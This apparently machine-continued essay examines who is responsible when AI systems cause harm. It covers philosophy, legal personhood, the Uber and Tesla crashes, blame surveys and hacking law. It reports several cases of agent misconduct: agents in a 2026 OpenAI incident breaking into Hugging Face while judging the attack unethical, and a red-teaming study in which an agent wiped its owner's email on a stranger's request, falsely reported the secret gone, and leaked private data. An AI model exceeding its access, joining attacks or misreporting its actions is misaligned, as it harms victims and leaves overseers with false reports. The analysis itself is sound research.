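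The family may still want someone to be punished. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that this desire cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame. He thinks people should instead take responsibility for their retributive feelings, which he compares to implicit biases. If he is right, the family's desire for punishment doesn't show that they are owed more than an honest answer from the manager and the engineers.

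### Does sharing responsibility weaken it?

If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, neither is only half responsible. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman concluded that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. Kiener agrees, and applies this to harm involving AI systems when each of several people did enough to cause it alone.

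In the care home, the learning method and the mattresses were harmful only in combination. Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, but it is unclear whether that makes the people behind the method and the mattresses less responsible than the two assassins. If causing something means transferring energy to it, they each contributed less than an assassin did, because neither contribution was enough by itself. They each contributed more if causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, because the resident would have lived if either the method or the mattresses had been absent, whereas the assassins' victim would have died even if one of them had stayed at home. Kiener avoids the problem by treating answerability as something a person either has or lacks, although the obligation to answer can be stronger or weaker.

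This is plausible for explanations and apologies, because one person's apology doesn't remove another's duty to apologize. It is less plausible for money, because the family should be compensated for its loss only once, so the more people who have to pay, the less each of them pays.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken it in practice. The manager may refer the family to the developer, who refers them to the regulator. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that people escape individual liability by pleading ignorance, pointing to their employer or saying they were powerless. Buddeberg keeps individual responsibility but argues that people also share a responsibility to keep examining how they develop and use AI, to discuss it with those it affects, and to make sure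 that particular tasks are assigned to someone. At the care home, that could have meant giving one person the job of asking, before the new mattresses arrived, what else in the building the sensors depended on.

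## Whether an AI system can itself intend harm or be responsible

David Danks, a philosopher, and Mike Kirby, a professor of computing, have proposed that the AI system itself may sometimes be responsible. Nearly everyone else who tries to close a responsibility gap looks for a responsible person. Danks and Kirby imagine an empty self-driving taxi that parks itself to reduce congestion and pollution. When a customer hails it, it sets off and hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

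Their proposal draws on medieval debates about how people can be responsible if God made them and already knows what they will do. Thomas Aquinas answered that the intellect presents possible actions and the will chooses among them, so people are responsible if they had more than one action to choose from. Danks and Kirby suggest that developers supply the taxi's "intellect" by programming what it can and cannot do, and that the taxi exercises a kind of "will" when it selects an action they did not specify. If the developers specified exactly how the taxi should behave at crosswalks, they are responsible for the injury. If the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developers did not have in mind, the taxi is responsible.

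A published reply objects that this gives developers an incentive to specify less, because they could reduce their own responsibility that way even where an explicit rule would save lives. The reply also argues that it is pointless to blame a thing without feelings, such as the taxi, which has no wish to avoid punishment. It compares the taxi to a statue of Theagenes, a famous athlete from the Greek island of Thasos. After Theagenes died, an enemy flogged the statue every night until it fell and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue, and the Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea.

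The first objection is convincing. Danks and Kirby could answer it by also holding the developers responsible for releasing a taxi that might misread an unusual crosswalk, but then it is unclear what blaming the taxi would add. The second objection is less convincing, because companies have no feelings either and people blame them all the time. According to the reply, blaming a company is a way of blaming the people in it. The 1987 ferry disaster casts doubt on that, since no individual's fault seemed serious enough to match the harm.

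Whether a system has intentions, whether it is a moral agent, and whether the law should treat it as a person are separate questions. A dog can intend to take food from a table without understanding that this is wrong, and a court can treat a company as a person without deciding whether it has a mind.

### Intentions

People often explain what an AI system does by its goals, as when they say that a self-driving taxi turned left because it was trying to avoid traffic. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks such explanations can be literally true. On his account, an intentional agent acts on beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be. He uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which a system passes if treating it as an agent explains and predicts its behaviour well. Dennett thought that passing this test was all there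 is to being an agent, but List regards it only as evidence, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

One could also describe a thermostat as believing the room is cold and wanting it warmer. To exclude thermostats, List requires that an explanation in terms of agency be clearly better than a mechanical one. He thinks a simple chess computer fails this test too, but that some AI systems are so complex that nobody could in practice explain their behaviour without mentioning goals.

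Sceptics reply that language models only produce statistically likely text and may give different users inconsistent answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs about the world would help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

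List goes further and argues that such systems could have free will, which for him also requires a choice between alternatives and control over the resulting action. A system has control if it would have acted in similar circumstances with the same goal, and would not have acted without that goal. The requirement of alternatives is harder to meet, and Porter and colleagues think AI systems don't meet it. List answers that the exact state of a computer's circuits may determine what happens next, while a description of what the system believes and wants leaves several actions open.

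A critic could object that the actions look open only because this description leaves out the details, but the same is true of people if human brains are deterministic too. List's answer therefore makes it hard to argue that prior causes excuse machines but not people. He doesn't conclude that machines are responsible, because he thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

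The Hugging Face incident provides unusual evidence about intentions because the agents recorded their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Their participation looks intentional by Anscombe's test, which is whether someone had a reason for acting.

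The record might be misleading, though. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites research in which models wrote valid-looking arguments for answers that in fact depended on the question's framing. Behavioural tests of intention don't rely on a model's own account.

If the agents intended the break-in, they had the intention that an intent-based account requires and that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. OpenAI would still be just as responsible, in the same way that handlers are responsible for a police dog's bite even if the dog intended it.

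### Moral agency

Sarma argues that today's language models cannot be moral agents because of how developers train them. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms. A rule forbids something specific, while a norm, such as the one against asserting things without enough evidence, also applies in situations that nobody listed. To respond to norms, a system must treat some boundaries as fixed instead of weighing them against its other goals. It must also be able to stop before crossing one, however much it would gain by going on.

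Sarma thinks the usual training method rules out both abilities. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to give each answer a single score, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Because every value is measured on the same scale, any value can be traded for another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training the system to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, in Sarma's view, because a refusal is another answer that scored well, and a cleverly worded request can make a harmful answer score better. An outside filter that blocks certain answers restrains the system but does not make it respond to norms.

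One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it replied that they were. Sarma holds that ChatGPT neither lied nor malfunctioned, and that the lawyers were wrong to treat it as something that could vouch for a claim.

Sarma concludes that if AI systems can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with people, and the responsibility gap is a "mirage". Designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers are accountable for encouraging users to trust the system as they would a professional, and operators are responsible for checking its work.

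The argument depends on the claim that maximising a score determines everything a trained model does. Sarma argues that evolution doesn't rule out human moral agency in the same way, because it selected people for reproductive success without making them calculate it at every moment. But that may also be true of language models, since developers use the score during training and a finished model does not normally consult it when it answers. A description of the training cannot settle whether the finished model has learned to treat anything as strictly off limits. Sarma also concedes that no outside observer could conclusively establish that a system, or even a human being, has the required abilities.

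Ruling out the machine as responsible doesn't show that the people around it are to blame. Matthias and Sparrow agree that the machine is not responsible, and their argument for a responsibility gap depends on that premise. To blame the people, Sarma needs a separate argument that they failed in some duty, which may be easy to make in the lawyers' case and impossible in others.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) reach a similar position without relying on how the systems are trained. They argue that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large companies, for anyone to persuade or deter them, and that an organisation using AI should therefore assign all responsibility for the resulting decisions to legitimate moral agents. This is easier to defend than Sarma's conclusion because it concerns how organisations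 should assign duties in advance and does not imply that someone must be to blame whenever something goes wrong.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with all of them, arguing that an artificial system could in principle be responsible because some artificial agents, such as companies, already are. A company can pursue goals that differ from those of its members, and its compliance department or ethics committee can judge whether a plan is permissible and stop it. Others can challenge its decisions with moral arguments and expect a reply. List would therefore have held the ferry company itself responsible for its sloppiness, as well as any individuals at fault.

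He does not argue that machines must be responsible whenever there is a gap to fill, since nobody would hold a hurricane responsible just because no person was to blame for the damage. An entity has to meet three conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
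- It has enough control to choose between its options.

Animals fail the first condition, and so did the AI systems that List knew of in 2021. The agents in the July incident are a harder case. They judged the attack unethical, which is half of what the condition requires, but most of them went ahead anyway. That doesn't prove they couldn't respond to that judgement, since people also do things they believe are wrong. One agent decided not to take part. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, a single refusal might be enough to show the capacity to respond, though Todd and Tognazzini's objection that the standard is too lenient also applies here.

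The comparison with companies also has a weakness, because a company responds to moral arguments through people who understand them. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members, and an AI system has no members. List replies that what matters is whether the whole responds to reasons, however it does so. That is a fair reply to someone who insists on human parts, but List has fewer existing examples of artificial responsibility than he suggests, because every company that has been held responsible for a wrong had people inside it.

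List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his article, objects that the first option is too strict. A medical system might diagnose patients more accurately than doctors do without being a moral agent, and banning it would lead to more deaths. The second option would make people fully liable for harm although, by assumption, they were not fully responsible for it. The comment instead proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

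The objection to the first option is weak on its own because List offers the second as an alternative. The objection to the second is stronger, but it treats having to pay as if it were a form of blame. Society can require a hospital to compensate an injured patient as a condition of using the system without anyone having to think the hospital did wrong.

### Legal personhood

Porter and colleagues report that legal scholars mostly oppose making AI systems legal persons. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate focuses too often on what AI systems really are. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can split up. For instance, a system could be liable to sanctions without being able to vote, or could make contracts whether or not it was conscious.

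Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. If it runs on open-source code by contributors around the world, there may be no identifiable maker to sue either. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Because shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owners fail to appear, sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money or halt its software, provided that the agent has a stable identity, such as an entry in a register.

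Legal personhood can also serve purposes other than making an entity pay damages. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the duties that local Māori believe they owe it as an ancestor.

The comparison with ships is helpful but incomplete. A ship is valuable and hard to copy, so arresting it pressures its owner to come to court. With an ownerless agent, there is no one to pressure, and another copy of its software may be running elsewhere under a different name. The impermanence that worries Schmitz and Bryson matters most here, because the victims would depend on whatever money the agent had left after paying for its servers. List suggests that any AI system that bears responsibility should be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. Somebody would have to arrange this before launching an agent that will outlive its owner.

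Legal personhood would settle who pays, but not whether the agent deserved blame. Leibo and colleagues would resist that distinction, because they think moral personhood is also a status that communities confer. Like anyone who thinks people are responsible because of the practice of blaming them, they therefore have to explain why a community would be mistaken if it declared Theagenes's statue guilty.

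The main practical worry about holding AI systems responsible is that companies would use them to avoid responsibility themselves. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves. List replies that directors and employees are still responsible for their own wrongdoing even though companies are legal persons, and that the people who design, authorise or operate an AI system would likewise remain responsible.

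This answer covers people who did something wrong, but it overlooks limited liability, the reason many businesses value corporate personhood. Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, so a business can put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. An AI system with its own legal personality and no assets would be ideal for this purpose. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the system liable alongside the people and companies behind it, rather than in their place. Victims of an ownerless agent could then sue the agent itself, and a company could not escape a claim by abandoning its system.

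## How much control supervisors have, and whom people blame

A company can pass responsibility to someone else by hiring them to watch its AI system, without making the system a legal person. If the system then does harm, that employee is the obvious person to blame, because their job was to prevent it. On a control-based account, blaming them is fair only if they had a realistic chance of preventing the harm.

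### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it can end up taking the blame, while people go on thinking of the machine as sound. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

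One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the operators how much water was left, so they had to judge it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed the accident on "human error", meaning error by the operators.

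Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Computers do most of the flying on such planes, so pilots get out of practice and pay less attention, and then have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilots cannot use that time well, they are the only ones who can be blamed under those rules.

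Elish doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes, or that the nearest person always takes the blame. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, partly because the public didn't hear about them until nearly two years after the first, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. That is plausible, but she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

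### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges against the driver were possible.

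The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had restricted its software's emergency braking to avoid false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. The car therefore depended on Vasquez in an emergency.

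She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Vasquez therefore had a realistic chance to save Herzberg, and she gave it up by watching her phone. Her responsibility can be traced to that choice, much as a drunk driver's can be traced to the drinking. But the NTSB concluded from decades of research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems for failures. Supervisors become more likely to stop paying attention and miss a rare failure as a system becomes more reliable.

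Uber did little to guard against this. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not determine legal fault.

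Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, as Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

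The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez was at fault, and in the last few seconds she had more control than anyone else. But Uber had more control over whether one person's inattention could kill someone. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car, changed a radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and used cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. It could have taken at least the first of these steps before the crash, since it had used two operators until recently. Under a control-based account, both Vasquez and Uber would be to blame.

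### A jury divides the fault

A criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, but a civil jury can divide the fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

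Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

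In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce them to about $128 million. In a brief supporting Tesla, business groups also objected to making carmakers liable for omitting features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of those groups, lists the appeal as pending.

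If the verdict stands, it will be a counterexample to the claim that the nearest human always takes the blame. The jury found that McGee's distraction did not excuse Tesla, which designed the system he was relying on. It held Tesla responsible for only a third of the crash, but it must also have thought the company's conduct deserved punishment, because it awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The percentage and the punitive award measure different things, and neither directly measures moral blame.

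### Owners who are not watching

Vasquez and McGee were both behind the wheel, but the owner of an AI agent may be asleep when it acts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that had email accounts, a chat service and long-term memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

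One researcher emailed a secret password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and she approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, who had not agreed to any of this, found that Ash could no longer use its email. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

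Other agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. A researcher who did not own the agent got it to hand over a list of 124 emails by pretending to be in a hurry. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. But the agents resisted some manipulation. For example, one refused to forge the sender's address on an email even after the researcher insisted that it was a harmless exercise.

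The study looked for weaknesses, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. The software was also at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even so, the study shows that an owner who relies on an agent's report may have false information about what the agent has done. Vasquez did not have this problem, because she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. To inspect an agent's work as Baum and colleagues propose, owners need records that do not come from the agent, such as the mailbox on the provider's website.

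Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the broken email: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open but suggest that agents can produce outcomes for which no single person can reasonably claim responsibility. That seems too pessimistic for this incident. The researcher approved a drastic step on someone else's account, and the people who set up the experiment gave the agents very broad powers without requiring the owner's consent for destructive actions. The owner also had considerable control before the reset, though little at the moment it happened.

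### Shared mistakes and bail decisions

To test how people divide blame, psychologists have described an accident to them and changed one detail at a time. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three such studies, with 786, 779 and 973 participants in the United States. In each story, a car killed a pedestrian. In most, one driver steered while a second monitored and could override the first, and either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The two ratings were so similar that Awad and colleagues combined them.

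When only the monitoring driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, people judged humans and machines about equally harshly. In the first study, the average was 84 for a machine and 87 for a human sharing a car with the other kind of driver. The results changed when the steering driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the monitoring driver failed to step in:

| Steering driver | Monitoring driver | Rating of steering driver | Rating of monitoring driver |
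|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People were more lenient towards a machine when a human had also made a mistake. This supports one half of Elish's idea, that a human's presence protects the technology. The other half, that the human takes on extra blame, has little support, because people blamed humans about as much alongside another human as alongside a machine.

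People may be reluctant to choose zero, which could explain some ratings that seem to conflict with a control-based account. In the second study, people gave 33 points to the passenger of a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve, although the passenger could do nothing about it. They gave a similar score, 36 points, to an ordinary car or its manufacturer when only the human driver was at fault.

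Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human and a machine both made mistakes. The Tesla jury did assign less than half of the fault to the company, but the $200 million it awarded in punitive damages was not lenient. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, while participants in these studies read a few sentences. The difference in blame between humans and machines also disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five.

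Blame is only one thing people may mean by responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tested eight meanings in two experiments with 200 participants each. They used real cases from Florida in which a court had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A human or an AI system advised on the decision in one experiment and made it in the other.

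Participants blamed the AI systems about as much as they blamed the humans, and were about as willing to say that the systems had caused the outcome or should compensate the victims. They also expected both to justify their decisions. But they were much more likely to say that humans had the task, the authority and the duty to protect people's rights. This is odd, because blaming someone usually presupposes that they failed in a duty. Participants may have been using "blame" loosely, as people do when they blame a storm for a power cut, or they may have been thinking of the company behind the system.

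### When an AI agent robs a bank

More recent experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame AI more than humans. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people held AI more responsible than its human partner in everyday tasks, while Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference in healthcare.

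Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern AI agents. They ran five studies with British and American participants, who read about an AI system that stole money by hacking into bank accounts. In one study, 159 people read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 for blame:

| What the user did | What the AI did | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told it to make money by hacking banks | Followed the instruction | 87 | 47 |
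| Told it to make money | Chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| Gave it neither the goal nor the method | Decided to seek power, and hacked banks to get money for it | 49 | 73 |

People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, which fits both the intent and control accounts of responsibility. The user wanted and directed the hacking in the first version but did neither in the second, so either difference could explain why blame for the user fell from 87 to 50. Giving the AI still more freedom in the third version hardly changed the ratings.

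Another study reversed the roles. Participants gave 87 points of blame to a human who hacked banks on an AI's instructions, and 47 to an AI that followed a human's instructions. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is free to refuse and an AI is not. If so, ordinary people agree with philosophers that responsibility requires some freedom to act otherwise, but they apply the requirement loosely, since they still put a lot of blame on an AI they thought could not refuse.

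Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, so skipping the tests did not seem to reduce its blame. This is relevant to the worry that intent-based accounts give companies a reason to avoid learning about risks. However, the user was a criminal in the first version and innocent in the second, which may have affected how people saw the developer.

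None of these experiments varies the designer's intentions and the operator's control independently. One that did could use four versions of the same accident, in which the designer either wanted the harm or tried to prevent it, and the operator had either a working stop button or a broken one. If people blamed the designer based only on the designer's intentions, and blamed the operator equally whether or not the button worked, that would support an intent-based account of ordinary blame. If they blamed the operator much less when the button was broken, whatever the designer wanted, control would matter too.

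Such an experiment might show that people do not separate intent from control as sharply as philosophers do. Carro and Lagnado interpret their results using the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory of "culpable control", which says that people judge how much control someone had over a harm. Alicke's idea of control includes whether the person acted freely, how directly they caused the harm, and whether they wanted and foresaw it, so intent to cause harm is part of control.

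### From blame to blameworthiness

Even a perfect survey would show only whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong person. Philosophers who base responsibility on the practice of blame still need a way to tell a community's considered judgements from its mistakes.

Carro and Lagnado retold the story of the innocent user but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when they had described a single system, even though the user's actions, intentions and control were the same. Different people took part in the two studies, and those who read about two components were older on average, which may explain some of the difference. The result still looks like a mistake, because it is hard to think of a moral reason for it.

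On Da Silva's definition, responsibility gaps depend on robust intuitions, and an intuition that changes with the description of the software is not robust. A philosopher who feels sure that someone must be to blame for an AI system's act should check whether they would still feel sure if the same events were described differently.

The experiments are also weak evidence about Danaher's retribution gap, in which people want to punish but there is no suitable target. Participants readily gave AI systems high scores for blame, but giving a score is easy and does not show whether punishing a machine would satisfy anyone.

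Surveys are more useful for detecting bias in how people assign blame. If people blame a machine less whenever a human has also made a mistake, their first impression of an accident is a poor guide to dividing blame between a supervisor and the company that built the system. In Tempe, investigators had to measure braking distance, lighting and sight lines to establish that Vasquez could have prevented the crash, and review the company's decisions to establish how much Uber could have done.

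## Laws that require proof of intent

Arizona prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide without showing that she wanted to hurt anyone or knew that she would. Laws against hacking usually do require proof of intent or knowledge. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that these laws assume a human intended the break-in.

That assumption matters in the United States because the Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law, rather than new rules, to keep AI companies careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under existing law.

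### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. To convict someone, prosecutors must prove that the person accessed a computer "without authorization" or went beyond the access they had. Under Justice Department guidance, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized.

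Suppose a new employee logs in to a colleague's account because the IT department told her it was hers. Her access is unauthorised, but she doesn't know the account is someone else's, so she lacks the guilty mind that the Act requires. If she knew whose account it was, never having heard of the Act would be no defence.

During the July break-in, only the agents seem to have been aware of the relevant facts. OpenAI's staff did not link their own alert to Hugging Face until 20 July, more than a week after the break-in began. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The Act, which security researchers have long criticized as too broad, may be too narrow for this case. If a criminal had set the same agents to work, prosecutors could charge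 the criminal.

Charging the company instead of an individual would help only a little. Federal courts can hold a company responsible for an employee's crime, but normally at least one employee must have committed it with the required knowledge. In 1987 an appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different bank employees knew, but other courts have treated this method with caution. Even if prosecutors could use it against OpenAI, they would be combining warning signs from before the break-in, which don't amount to awareness of the break-in.

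### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm's experiment shows that the agents did the kind of thing that hacking laws forbid, but a prosecutor lacks clear proof of OpenAI's intent. An employee who did the same things would have known what they were doing, and a court could attribute the crime to OpenAI. The agents' records contain similar evidence of knowledge, since some agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. But American law has no settled rule that what software "knows" counts as the knowledge of the company running it.

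The best argument for such a rule would be that OpenAI controlled its agents. It trained them, chose their tasks and could shut them all down, which is more power than any employer has over its staff. That control may be a good reason to hold the company liable, but it doesn't show that anyone there had a guilty mind.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, and thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases.

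### When ignorance becomes knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, the attorney who told Johnson that companies can no longer claim surprise, thinks repeated incidents could solve prosecutors' problem of proving intent. He argues that once agents have broken into other people's computers several times, a company that lets it happen again is "at a minimum knowing".

This confuses two kinds of knowledge. A woman whose dog has bitten three visitors knows that it bites. If she leaves the gate open and it bites the postman while she is out, she has taken a serious risk but didn't know it was biting him. Under the *Model Penal Code*, she is reckless, and she would have acted knowingly only if she had been practically certain that someone would get bitten.

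Kajunju's argument therefore gets stronger as break-ins become more common. If nearly every large test without safeguards ended with agents breaking into somebody else's system, a company running another would be practically certain that it would end the same way, even if it couldn't name the victim. A court might accept that as knowledge. The argument is weaker for what happened in July. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one in May on RubyGems, a service for sharing software, but these came to light only after July, so they show only what OpenAI knows now.

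The argument also gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents, because each disclosure could be used to prove what they knew if another incident occurs. Stanciuc notes that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models. Complying would create this kind of evidence.

### The suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed that lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue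 systems.

LASST tries to establish "knowingly" by alleging both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reports.

The agents' own writing is good evidence of what they were aware of. The legal difficulty is that a court would have to decide that software can know things and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

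The allegation about employees is legally ordinary but harder to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the complaint's account that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. LASST also points to the decisions to disable safeguards and to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. This suggests that people at OpenAI knew the agents had misbehaved. Wilful blindness, however, requires that somebody suspected the agents would attack outsiders and avoided finding out. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July did not understand the earlier signs. Internal messages from the two days before the tests resumed could be the most important evidence in the case.

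LASST's case could end without any decision about knowledge. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. Hugging Face, the actual victim, is not a party. LASST says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident, but a judge could find that insufficient.

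The Unfair Competition Law also gives LASST an alternative claim, because it covers unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones. LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This claim depends less on proving what anyone knew about the break-in, and may be more promising.

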